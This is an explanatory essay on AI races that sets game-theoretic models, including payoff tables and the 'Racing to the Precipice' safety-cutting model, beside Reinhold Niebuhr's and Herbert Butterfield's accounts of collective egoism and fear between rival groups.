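# Collective egoism and game-theoretic models of AI races

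## The puzzle of a race that its runners say they do not want

In an AI race, companies or countries each try to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. A developer that tests its systems for longer gives its rivals time to get ahead. Yet many of the people building these systems say they would prefer a slower pace. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country faces intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to help develop the means of slowing everyone together. The signers included senior executives, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). Even people with that much influence over the pace of the work evidently did not think they could slow it down by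 themselves.

One explanation is that the competing groups are selfish and hide it from themselves, even when most of their members are decent. This idea comes from Christian realism, a school of Protestant political thought which holds that self-interest and pride persist in all politics and that power as well as conscience must check them. Its leading figure was the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1892–1971). According to Patterson's *The Making of a Christian Realist*, the diplomat George Kennan called him "the father of us all", and Martin Luther King Jr. counted him among the two major intellectual influences on his life. Niebuhr called the selfishness of a nation, class or institution collective egoism, and he thought it stronger and less checked than the selfishness of the members. On this view, an AI company's staff can sincerely wish for a slower race while its leaders persuade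 themselves that the world is safest with their own company in front.

Theorists who model races usually start from the incentives, which they think would trap even decent, clear-sighted people. Suppose five developers each plan six months of safety testing. One cuts its testing to five months to launch first, the others follow to avoid losing customers, and then one cuts to four. In a race to the bottom like this, each competitor cuts safety because the others do, until all run more risk than any of them wanted. No developer here has deceived itself or anyone else, and none need be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the same kind of trap can catch players whatever their goals. Two charities, each convinced that its own AI would do the most good, could race as hard as two firms chasing profit.

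### Two games from one story

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, a set of possible moves for each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of moves. The payoff is a number that represents how much the player wants that outcome, for whatever reason. A player's best response is the move that brings it the highest payoff given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of moves in which every player is making a best response to the others, so none can gain by changing only its own move. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care more about being together. Being together at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who left would end up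 sitting alone. A game can have several equilibria, as this one does, and an equilibrium can be bad for every player.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), gives a small model of an AI race that produces two quite different games depending on a single number. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, nothing changes and each gets 0. If only one races, it builds a decisive AI first, and with some probability it loses control of it and brings disaster on both. If both race, each has an even chance of building the AI first, with the same risk of disaster. For illustration, suppose a safe win is worth 100, a rival's safe win −100, and disaster −900.

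If the chance of disaster is 5 percent, a developer that races alone can expect 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 95 − 45 = 50. Its rival, which holds back, can expect −95 − 45 = −140. If both race, their chances of winning and losing cancel out, leaving each with only the expected loss from disaster, −45. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| 5% chance of disaster | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
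| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −140, 50 |
| **A races** | 50, −140 | −45, −45 |

If B holds back, A gets 50 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −45 by racing and −140 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same goes for B, so both race and each ends up with −45 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Its only Nash equilibrium is for both to race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this picture with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, though they think it is wrong for AI. They warn against putting much weight on the figures beyond their order.

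B's promise to hold back would not help, because A's best response is to race whether or not it believes B. Even if A believes B completely, it expects 50 from racing and 0 from holding back. The players can avoid the race only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty, or if they play repeatedly with no known last round, so that each can punish the other later for racing now. Nash saw the second possibility in the early 1950s, when he commented on the first experiment with the game. Repeated play helps less if the first developer to finish wins permanently, because there may then be no later round in which to punish anyone.

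If the chance of disaster rises to 20 percent and nothing else changes, a lone racer can expect 80 − 180 = −100, and the one who holds back can expect −80 − 180 = −260. If both race, each can expect −180.

| 20% chance of disaster | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −260, −100 |
| **A races** | −100, −260 | −180, −180 |

If B holds back, A now does best to hold back too, because even winning the race is a bad bet. If B races, A still does best to race. So there are two equilibria, and both sides prefer the one in which nobody races. This is a trust game: each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Philosophers often call it a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can bring down a stag together but may each be tempted to go off alone after a hare. (Some economists use "trust game" for a different game, in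 which the players move in turn.)

A's best choice now depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. A does worse by 100 if it races when B holds back, and by 80 if it holds back when B races. A should therefore hold back if it puts the chance of B's doing the same above 80/180, or about 44 percent. This threshold falls sharply as the danger rises. At an 11 percent chance of disaster, just past the point where the prisoner's dilemma ends, A would need to be about 90 percent sure that B will hold back. At a 50 percent chance, it would need to be only 11 percent sure. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) draw the same lesson for a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, arguing that the worse a race would be compared with mutual restraint, the less perfectly an agreement has to be verified.

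A promise can help in this game, since a developer that expects its rival to hold back has no reason to break its word. But its value is limited, because a developer that secretly means to race also does better if its rival holds back (−100 instead of −180) and would make the same promise as an honest one. Inspection is harder to fake. Katzke and Futerman distinguish commitment, which lowers the payoff for breaking one's word, from verification, which leaves the payoffs unchanged and lets each side see what the other is doing. They doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to a state's survival, so cooperation would have to depend mostly on verification.

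In the LessWrong model, one game changes into the other when the chance of disaster is high enough that racing alone stops being worth it. If disaster is nine times as bad as a safe win is good, as in the tables, this happens at a 10 percent chance of disaster; if it is ninety-nine times as bad, it happens at 1 percent. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described the AI companies' position in the summer of 2026 as "the classic prisoner's dilemma". That may be right, but the employees' complaint that slowing down alone would put a company at too great a disadvantage fits both tables equally well, because in both the side that holds back while the other races gets the worst payoff.

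### How to tell the two accounts apart

Niebuhr wrote about sin and pride, and game theorists write about payoffs, so it is easy to miss where their accounts disagree. Both predict that a race will continue, so its continuing cannot show which is right. A fair comparison requires knowing what each account predicts would happen if only the incentives changed, and if only the psychology changed.

Suppose first that the chance of disaster is 5 percent and that governments change the incentives by fining any developer that races, which they can reliably detect. A fine of 60 would lower the payoff for racing alone from 50 to −10 and turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. A fine above 95 would make holding back the best move whatever the rival did. If incentives alone explain the race, developers who understand a fine of that size should stop racing. A follower of Niebuhr would also expect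 the fine to help somewhat, because Christian realists put great weight on power as a restraint. But if collective egoism is at work, some groups should go on racing, or keep trying to escape the rule, even when holding back would serve them better, and their leaders should have high-minded reasons why the rule was never meant for them.

A second test would leave out the fine and change the psychology. The groups would see the danger accurately and take no pride in coming first, but face the same consequences as before. With a 5 percent chance of disaster, the incentive account predicts that they would race exactly as hard, while Niebuhr's account predicts that they would ease off. The change has to be in the group, because Niebuhr held that decent people routinely make up selfish groups, so swapping in kinder executives would not test his account. An experimenter could, for instance, give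 the same payoffs to individuals and to groups and see whether the groups compete more.

One difficulty is that a payoff already measures what a player wants. If a nation hates coming second, a game theorist can assign a lower payoff to coming second, and then no result could ever be evidence against the incentive account. The comparison with psychology only works if "incentives" means consequences that an outsider could record without asking the players how they feel, such as money gained, territory lost or the real chance of an accident. How a group perceives those consequences, and how much it minds them, then counts as psychology.

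The two tables show why this matters. Suppose the evidence supports a 20 percent chance of disaster, but A's leaders have come to believe in 5 percent. They will race even against a rival they fully trust, because racing is their best response given that belief. An observer would think they were in a prisoner's dilemma, but an agreement would serve them if they could see the odds. Roussel and colleagues similarly observe that states act on the danger they perceive rather than the actual danger. Whether such a case favours Niebuhr depends on where the 5 percent came from. It could be an honest mistake or self-deception, meaning a belief that people hold because it flatters or serves them, without admitting that this is why.

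Models of races treat causes like pride and hostility in two ways, which support different conclusions. Some models leave these causes out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that care only about profit, so a disaster matters to them only because it would end their profits. The model also leaves out conscience, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the wider losses to society would find restraint easier. If purely profit-seeking firms still race under some conditions, pride is not needed to produce a race under those conditions. Real firms may still have pride, and it may affect how hard they race.

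Other models represent the cause as a number. Roussel and colleagues use one figure between 0 and 1, the winner's advantage, to cover hostility between two countries, how much the loser shares in the benefits, and how fast a lead in AI becomes a military lead. A mutual pause holds more easily when this figure is lower. The LessWrong model can also express hostility as a number. If each developer rates a rival's safe win at −300 instead of −100, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent, the game is still a trust game, but each side now has to be about 62 percent sure the other will hold back before it does so itself, up from 44 percent. This gives an idea of how much hostility matters, but the −300 is an assumption. The model doesn't explain why A dreads B's victory that much, whether A is right to, or whether racing makes the dread worse. Niebuhr offered an explanation for feelings of that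 kind, but it would not yield a figure.

Another gap is that Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single rational actor. They list this among the limits of their model, since real policy comes out of contests among many people inside the country. Niebuhr's claim is about what happens to people's motives when they act together as a nation or a company, and a model that treats the group as a single player from the start cannot test it.

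## The Christian realist account of group selfishness

Niebuhr formed his view of groups as a parish minister in Detroit, where he served from 1915 to 1928 while the car industry expanded. Henry Ford gave humanitarian reasons for his labour policies, but after visiting workers' homes, Niebuhr concluded that the policies made Ford rich and turned the men into cogs. Patterson records him later saying, "I cut my eyeteeth fighting Ford." Niebuhr came to describe nations and classes in much the same way, as pursuing their own gain and calling it a service to others.

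Niebuhr made the general argument in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), written after he had moved to Union Theological Seminary in New York. He argued against religious and secular reformers who expected goodwill and education to gradually make nations and classes less selfish, as they sometimes do with individuals. According to Law & Liberty's *Reinhold Niebuhr, Christian Democratic Realist*, the reformers thought virtue would grow with knowledge, but Niebuhr thought the connection was too weak to keep peace between large groups.

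### How decent members make a selfish group

Niebuhr's central claim, made in the book's introduction, is that every human group has "less reason to guide and to check impulse" than its members show in their personal relationships. Groups are also less able to understand what others need, so their egoism is less restrained.

Niebuhr thought groups were more selfish than individuals partly because they lack a rational force strong enough to check their impulses. A person tempted to cheat a friend can imagine how the friend would feel and decide against it, because the mind that has the impulse can also judge it. Loyalty, fear and shared interest hold a group together, but it has no single mind and can reason only through arrangements such as debates, courts, newspapers or a board of directors. Niebuhr thought these arrangements were seldom strong enough to restrain the impulses on which the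 group's unity depends.

The other cause is that individual egoisms compound. Niebuhr wrote that selfish impulses have "a more vivid expression and a more cumulative effect" when people join them in a common impulse than when they express them separately. In his chapter on nations, he explained that most people want more power and prestige than they will ever have, and can enjoy their nation's power as if it were their own. People's unselfishness adds to the effect. A soldier who dies for his country strengthens it against its neighbours, whatever it is fighting for. Niebuhr called this the paradox of patriotism, writing that "patriotism transmutes individual unselfishness into national egoism." An engineer who gives up evenings and weekends for a company's mission may be doing something similar.

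If weak collective reasoning is the main cause of group selfishness, a company with an independent board and open internal debate should behave noticeably better than one without them. If compounding matters more, a devoted staff could make a company more dangerous even when its procedures are good.

Niebuhr added that groups know one another mostly at second hand. Sympathy depends on seeing that someone is in need, and a citizen rarely meets the foreigners whom a tariff puts out of work. Little, reassessing the book decades later, emphasizes the idea that individuals have some natural sympathy for their own kind, but nations find it hard or impossible to extend such sympathy to one another. Niebuhr thought size made the problem worse because a larger group has more power to defy outsiders and more trouble reaching a considered common purpose.

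Niebuhr thought nations were poor at self-criticism, which might otherwise help them correct themselves. He called self-criticism "a kind of inner disunity". A nation preparing for conflict needs unity, and it has trouble distinguishing citizens who question its conduct from those who help the enemy, so it tends to punish its moral rebels along with its criminals. The critics are usually a minority, and the group has less patience with them when it feels more threatened.

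The argument ends with national hypocrisy, which Niebuhr called "perhaps the most significant moral characteristic of a nation" and thought served a purpose. People will make some sacrifices for a community because it is theirs, but they will make greater ones if they also believe that it stands for justice or civilisation. A government that admitted to fighting for markets would lose the loyalty that depends on this belief. One of Niebuhr's examples was the Spanish–American War of 1898, which the United States entered in the name of Cuban freedom and ended in possession of the Philippines. President McKinley presented the new territory as a duty that events had thrust upon the country. Little infers that moral language, when statesmen use it without self-criticism, diverts attention from their real motives.

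Niebuhr concluded that "the selfishness of human communities must be regarded as an inevitability" (quoted in Law & Liberty). He thought only groups with competing interests could check this selfishness where it was excessive, and only by adding coercion to moral and rational persuasion. He still saw a role for persuasion, but did not expect it to work by itself between groups of unequal power.

Niebuhr's evidence has a weakness, because his individuals are mostly friends, relatives and neighbours, while his groups are mostly rival nations and classes. According to an EBSCO overview of his work, he thought the family could largely hold self-centredness in check. But family members know and depend on one another. Two strangers bargaining over a used car, with no court to appeal to, might behave no better than two governments. Niebuhr had no like-for-like comparison of individuals and groups,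 which psychologists later made in the laboratory. He later came to think that his title had flattered individuals, and in *Man's Nature and His Communities* (1965) he passed on a friend's suggestion that it should have been "The Not So Moral Man in His Less Moral Communities".

### Insecurity, pride and self-deception

*Moral Man* leaves open why a group's selfishness should exceed its needs. A nation with enough land, or a company with enough customers, might be expected to stop seeking more. Niebuhr answered this in *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, whose first volume appeared in 1941, beginning with the individual.

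Human beings are limited creatures who can imagine having no limits. Animals are also mortal, but people can foresee death and failure years ahead and can always imagine being safer or greater than they are, which makes them anxious. In *Man the Sinner*, Patterson quotes Niebuhr's comparison with a sailor climbing a mast, who is anxious both about reaching the crow's nest above him and about falling into the waves below. The anxiety is not itself a sin, because it also motivates most worthwhile effort. A person can respond by accepting some insecurity, which Niebuhr thought required trust in God, or by trying to eliminate all insecurity.

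The second response, which Niebuhr called pride, is to seek security through power. *Existential Anthropology*, an earlier chapter of Patterson's book, traces evil to man's unwillingness "to accept his finitude and admit his insecurity". Niebuhr called this refusal inevitable but not necessary, meaning that he expected to find it everywhere but still held people responsible for it. Power cannot provide this security, and Patterson writes that the desire for it "is never satisfied". A ruler who conquers a province has a longer border to defend and more to lose, so his fear returns despite his greater power, and he can always think of another province that would make him safe.

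Patterson and other interpreters disagree about whether pride or insecurity comes first. Patterson puts insecurity first. In *Niebuhr on Human Nature*, Moore (2020) says that pride leads to insecurity, and that the will to power is a flawed attempt to deal with that insecurity. The disagreement may matter less than it seems, since on either reading pride and insecurity reinforce each other. Patterson also reports that Niebuhr saw two reasons why people seek power. Some feel self-sufficient and do not notice how vulnerable they are, while others feel vulnerable and hope power will make them secure. In a race, the leader could therefore be continuing out of confidence and the runner-up out of fear.

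Niebuhr distinguished three kinds of pride besides the pride of power. Intellectual pride treats one's partial knowledge as final. A thinker who has it sees the errors of all his predecessors but cannot imagine making similar ones. Moral pride makes one's standards the measure of everyone else, and spiritual pride claims God's approval for them. Niebuhr blamed history's worst cruelties on the self-righteous. In Patterson's summary, most evil comes from respectable people who are unaware of their own faults.

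That ignorance is partly deliberate. Niebuhr held that this self-deception was neither an honest mistake nor a plain lie. Someone who claims to be safer, wiser or more just than he is has some inkling that the claim is false, because he made it up. He finds it easier to believe once other people believe it, so on this view much of his effort to deceive them is an effort to quiet his own doubts.

Pride and the will to power both depend on self-deception. A government that admitted its last increase in power had left it no safer would have little reason to seek the next one, and its original anxiety would return. If it admitted that its principles happened to suit its interests, it could no longer feel entitled to overrule everyone else. Groups deceive themselves more easily than individuals do, since each member hears the others repeat the flattering story and can take their agreement as evidence.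 Niebuhr therefore thought the group "more arrogant, hypocritical, self-centered and more ruthless" than the individual (quoted in Patterson).

The psychologist Carl Rogers disagreed almost completely with Niebuhr about human nature. After thirty years as a therapist, Rogers thought that people's main difficulty was despising themselves and that they rarely loved themselves too much. Patterson suggests that Niebuhr might have answered that self-contempt can be a disguised form of pride. This defence is risky because, if boasting and self-contempt both count as pride, it is hard to say what a person without pride would be like. A better reply is that Rogers was describing unhappy individuals who had come to him for help. Someone can think poorly of himself and still think very highly of his country, and Niebuhr's argument about compounding gives a reason why he might.

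Patterson also points out that Niebuhr wrote about the sins of the strong and almost never about sloth or indifference, and this criticism is harder to answer. Niebuhr's friend John Bennett thought he left apathy out of his doctrine because he was so incapable of it himself. But a company can neglect a safety test because it is disorganised, or because nobody wanted the job. Anyone who looks for collective egoism in an AI race therefore has to rule out carelessness first.

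### Butterfield's frightened rivals

In Niebuhr's account, groups want more than they need. The English historian Herbert Butterfield (1900–1979), also a Christian, thought that much less than that could cause a catastrophe. He argued this in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), a lecture reprinted the next year in *History and Human Relations*. He observed that each side in a war sees only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, a historian often finds a conflict between one "half-right" that was perhaps too wilful and another that was perhaps too proud, and behind them both "a terrible predicament".

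Butterfield had illustrated the predicament in *Christianity and History* (1949) with two enemies locked in a room, each holding a pistol. Both would like to throw the pistols out of the window, but neither can safely go first, and it is hard to think of a way to do it. He argued in the later essay that the greatest war in history could come about "without the intervention of any great criminals", between two powers that were both desperate to avoid it. Political scientists now call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe and provoke a response.

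So far this resembles the trust game, in which two developers would each hold back if they were sure enough that the other would too. Butterfield added an explanation of why they stay unsure. Each side knows that it means no harm and assumes that the other knows this too. When its rival arms, it concludes that the rival must be planning to attack, since it sees no reason for the rival to be afraid. In Butterfield's words, "you cannot enter into the other man's counter-fear". He called this condition Hobbesian fear, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes.

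A small calculation shows how much this mistake can matter. Suppose developer A thinks its rival B is equally likely to be decent, and hold back, or hostile, and race. Then B starts building an enormous data centre. A hostile B would certainly do that, but a decent, frightened B would also do it nine times out of ten. The data centre is therefore weak evidence of hostility, and A should still put the chance that B is decent at about 47 percent (0.45 divided by 0.95). In the example of the two developers, with a 20 percent chance of disaster, that is just enough for A to hold back. But suppose A cannot imagine that anyone would be afraid of it, and so thinks a decent B would build the data centre only one time in ten. A's estimate that B is decent then falls to 9 percent (0.05 divided by 0.55), and A races, which confirms B's own fears.

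Butterfield blamed much of the blindness on self-righteousness. A side that is sure of its own virtue has trouble imagining that it frightens people. The encyclopedia article *Herbert Butterfield* quotes his warning about a conflict between "giant organized systems of self-righteousness", each glad that the other's sins gave it an excuse for more hatred. He thought some of the fear would remain even between people who were trying hard to be fair. Sharp (2003), in *Herbert Butterfield, the English School and the civilizing virtues of diplomacy*, traces Butterfield's ideas about diplomacy to his conviction that nobody can fully understand another person's experience of life.

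The Spectator's *Reviews of the Week* objected when the book came out that Butterfield carried charity "almost to excess", because the power of bad men is never negligible. The objection has force when applied to 1939 instead of 1914, since Hitler was not a frightened man who would have disarmed if he had understood his neighbours. Butterfield's argument allows for such cases, though. It shows that a catastrophic conflict is weak evidence of a villain, since ordinary greed and wilfulness in a bad enough situation would also produce such a conflict. In practice, each side has to decide which kind of rival it faces during the conflict, and self-righteousness makes it too ready to decide that the rival is a Hitler.

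Butterfield's position is therefore somewhere between Niebuhr's and the game theorists'. Even two clear-sighted governments could end up in a security dilemma, since neither can see into the other's mind and misplaced trust is dangerous. But each would take into account the fear it causes in the other. Butterfield's account adds to what the incentives explain only where groups fail to do this.

### Waltz's objection

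The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz raised the best-known objection to explanations of this kind in *Man, the State, and War* (1959). He sorted theories about the causes of war into three "images", by whether they locate the main cause in human nature, the internal character of states, or the system of states. He explained in a later preface that an image leaves some things out to concentrate on those presumed to be fundamental. He put Niebuhr in the first group, together with Augustine and Spinoza.

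Waltz objected that human nature is always present, so it cannot explain why war breaks out at some times and not others. If it caused the war of 1914, he argued, it must equally have caused the peace of 1910. He added that human nature is complicated enough to support almost any hypothesis, since history has many examples of both cruelty and kindness. And if sin is the basic cause of war but nobody can remove it, anyone who wants to prevent a war will have to work on something else, such as institutions. These supposedly secondary causes then provide most of the explanation.

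Waltz himself emphasized the third image. No government above states protects them, so each has to look after itself, and wars occur because nothing prevents them. He illustrated this with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which a hunter who is neither greedy nor foolish may still abandon the stag for a hare because he fears that another hunter will do so first.

Christian realists' best reply is that the inclination may be constant while its expression varies. The inclination would still be part of the explanation for a conflict, even if something else triggered it. On this view, pride and fear depend on how insecure a group is, how much power it has and what checks it faces. German leaders were no more sinful in 1914 than in 1910, but they had more reason to worry about Russia, which was rearming and building railways towards their border. Niebuhr's own arguments include these variables, since he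 thought that larger and more powerful groups behaved worse and that opposing power could restrain them.

Difficulties in Waltz's own position give the reply some support. Europe had no government above its states in 1910 either, so the lack of one cannot by itself explain why war came in 1914. Waltz recognised this. He treated the system of states as a condition that permits wars, and traced the causes of particular wars to people and governments. The constancy objection therefore applies to any single permanent cause, including the one Waltz emphasised.

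Waltz's argument also counts less against *Moral Man* than against *The Nature and Destiny of Man*. The earlier book compares how the same people behave at home and as members of a nation. If they behave worse in one setting than in the other, the settings explain the difference, even if human nature is constant. The argument is more damaging to a claim that universal pride explains why a particular race broke out.

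If pride varies with circumstances, however, anyone who uses it as an explanation has to say in advance which circumstances will make it worse. Otherwise the explanation can be adjusted to fit any outcome. Insecurity is the least useful of the three variables, because Niebuhr thought that both secure and insecure groups seek power. The predictions for power and checks are clearer, since the will to dominate should increase with power and decrease with checks. Pride must also explain behavior that consequences alone don't. A regulator's fine, for example, might restrain a company simply because fines cost money, which can be explained without pride.

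### Predictions for a technology race

Writers on AI have so far used Niebuhr mainly for other purposes. Noreen Herzfeld, in *In Our Image* (2002), drew on his understanding of the image of God, the way in which the Bible says human beings resemble their creator, to ask what people hope to reproduce when they build intelligent machines. Her question was about the individual mind. Niebuhr's argument about groups applies more directly to a race, whatever technology the competitors are building. It leads to seven predictions, some of which would also follow from incentives alone.

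1. Groups will race beyond what their interests justify. The test is whether a group keeps racing after the recorded consequences have made holding back the better choice, for instance when the chance of disaster is 20 percent and inspectors have shown that the rival is holding back. If groups reliably stop at that point, Niebuhr's account has lost its most important prediction.

2. A group will race harder than its members would if each of them faced the same choice alone. Niebuhr's account would be in trouble if individuals with the same information and the same stakes competed just as fiercely.

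3. Errors about risk and about rivals will favour the group's own wishes. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth, at least roughly. A company with a lead should tend to find its own technology safe and its rivals' reckless. That pattern isn't enough to prove self-deception, because people who think a technology is safe are more likely to join a company that builds it. It would be more telling if the same people's estimates moved when their interests changed, without any new evidence about the danger.

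4. Each group will underestimate how much it frightens the others. This prediction is Butterfield's. A group should describe its own build-up as defensive and the same build-up by a rival as aggressive, and it should be surprised when the rival responds. A group that accurately predicted its rival's fear and raced regardless would fit the incentive account better.

5. Pledges without outside enforcement will give way once they become costly, and leaders will have high-minded reasons for abandoning them. Broken pledges alone do not distinguish the accounts, because clear-sighted players also break their word in a prisoner's dilemma. The informative cases are those in which keeping the pledge would still have served the group's interests. The reasons matter too: Niebuhr would expect leaders to believe them, at least in part, and to repeat them to their own staff as well as to the public.

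6. Groups will turn new safety into new ambition. Christianity Today's *Reinhold Niebuhr’s Concept of Power* (1962) applies his thought to atomic energy, which offered security and constant insecurity at the same time, and finds that people credit their achievements with "an unwarranted progress and security". But incentives can produce something similar. If better engineering cuts the chance of disaster from 20 percent to 5 percent, the two developers go from a game in which both might hold back, for a payoff of 0, to one in which both race and expect −45. They are worse off because the technology became safer, and neither was proud. What Niebuhr's account adds is that groups will also overrate the protection, and so take more risk than the real improvement would justify.

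7. The excess will be greatest where a group has the most power and the fewest checks on it. Among groups with similar incentives, those that silence their critics, answer to no outside authority and face no equal rival should make the most self-serving errors. This is the prediction on which the reply to Waltz depends. If the errors were just as large in groups with strong critics and independent oversight, Christian realists could still say that all groups are proud, but they could no longer use pride to explain why some race more recklessly than others.

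## The precipice model: how rational teams cut safety

In the best-known model of an AI race, teams know exactly how dangerous their work is and want to avoid a disaster, but they still cut their precautions. The model does not assume pride or self-deception. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented it in a short report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which *AI & Society* published in 2016. Roussel and colleagues credit it with first formalising the race to the bottom in AI. Every team in the model races and decides how much safety to give up for speed, whereas each side in the two-developer games described earlier could only race or hold back.

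### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which represents its talent, money and other resources. Capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions. Because precautions take time, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins.

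The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse a team finds a rival's safe success than its own, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as disaster). Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's safe success as 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

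The maximum capability μ measures how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. Taking full precautions always lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 1, that point equals the whole gap in capability between the strongest and weakest possible teams, so the weakest team could tie with the strongest if it took no precautions and the strongest took them all. If μ is 10, skipping all precautions would make up only a tenth of the gap.

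The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, which depends on what they know about one another. Armstrong and colleagues solved three cases.

### When no team knows how strong it is

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard it would be to build an AI. Since nothing distinguishes the teams, all n teams choose the same safety level in equilibrium, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

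To find that level, consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

The team's score rises by ε, which increases its chance of winning by about ε/μ. A win is worth s to the team, because that is the probability that its AI succeeds. A rival's win is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the increased chance of winning is worth ε × se/μ.

But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. This lowers its expected payoff by ε/n.

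If the gain is larger than the cost, the team will cut further, and if it is smaller, the team will restore some of its precautions. The teams stop adjusting when the two are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams take complete precautions. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

With more rivals, a team is less likely to win, so its own recklessness is less likely to cause the disaster, while the reward for edging ahead stays the same.

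With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50 percent chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, because it has a 50 percent chance of winning and its AI would then have a 50 percent chance of working. If both took complete precautions, each could expect 0.5. But if one team takes complete precautions, the other does best by lowering its safety level to about 0.82, which raises its expected payoff to 0.54. The first team's best reply is then about 0.70. Further replies bring the level to 0.62, then 0.57, and eventually close to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet effect.

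The teams stop cutting there because each still wants a working AI if it wins. A team that cut its safety to 0.4 would win about 60 percent of the time instead of 50, but its payoff would fall slightly, from 0.25 to 0.24. Even so, each team ends up with half the payoff it could have had.

### When each team knows its own strength

Suppose now that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. In equilibrium it chooses

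s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. Stronger teams take more precautions. A strong team will probably win, so it has a lot to lose if its AI fails. A weak team wins only if all the others are even weaker, so its precautions protect a prize that it will probably never have. A given cut in safety also increases a weak team's chance of winning by a larger proportion.

In the example with two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team's safety is half its capability, so the stronger team always wins. The higher of two random capabilities averages two-thirds, so the winner's safety averages one-third and the chance of disaster is 67 percent. Even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.5, which is what every team chose without information about capability. Weak teams cut their precautions because they know they are weak, and stronger teams cut theirs in response.

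If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to two-thirds of capability and the chance of disaster falls to 56 percent. With the same enmity and no information, both teams take complete precautions and there is no risk.

### When everyone knows everything

If all the capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the second team:

s = lead/e, up to a maximum of 1.

This follows from what the runner-up would have to do to win. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 in capability and has a safety level of s. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety level to just below s − 0.2. The runner-up would then value its own win at about s − 0.2, compared with (1 − e)s for a win by the leader. So it gains by overtaking only if es is more than 0.2, and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.2/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

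At an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. The runner-up could win by dropping its own safety to 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because winning that way and letting the leader win are both worth 0.2 to it. At an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2.

A leader whose advantage is at least as large as the enmity can take every precaution. If the two best teams are exactly level, they take none, even though both know this makes disaster certain. Neither can improve its payoff by changing only its own choice.

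With two teams and μ = 1, the lead averages one-third, so the chance of disaster at e = 1 is 67 percent, the same as under private information. At e = 0.5 it is 42 percent, partly because a quarter of races have a lead above 0.5 and are completely safe.

### What raises and lowers the danger

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for a race between two teams:

| Weight of skill and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
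|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Danger falls as skill matters more, because cutting corners then gives a team less of an advantage. When μ is close to 0, skill hardly matters and the only equilibrium is for teams to take almost no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought that the technology mostly determines μ, so they suggested directing research towards kinds of AI in which taking risks brings little reward. But anything that reduced the score teams lose by taking precautions would also lower the danger. If complete safety lowered a team's score by half a point instead of a whole one, the effect would be the same as doubling μ.

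Lower enmity also reduces the danger or leaves it unchanged. If enmity were 0, a team would gain nothing by beating a rival, so it would have no reason to cut safety. The paper's suggestions include building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Teams can also reduce enmity, in the model's sense, without liking each other any better. Bova and colleagues analyse a windfall clause, under which developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. If every team pledged half the prize to causes that they all valued as highly as their own success, effective enmity would halve. In the table's first row, that would cut the risk under public information from 67 to 42 percent. Teams could make the clause take effect only once every competitor had signed, so that none could hold out while the others paid.

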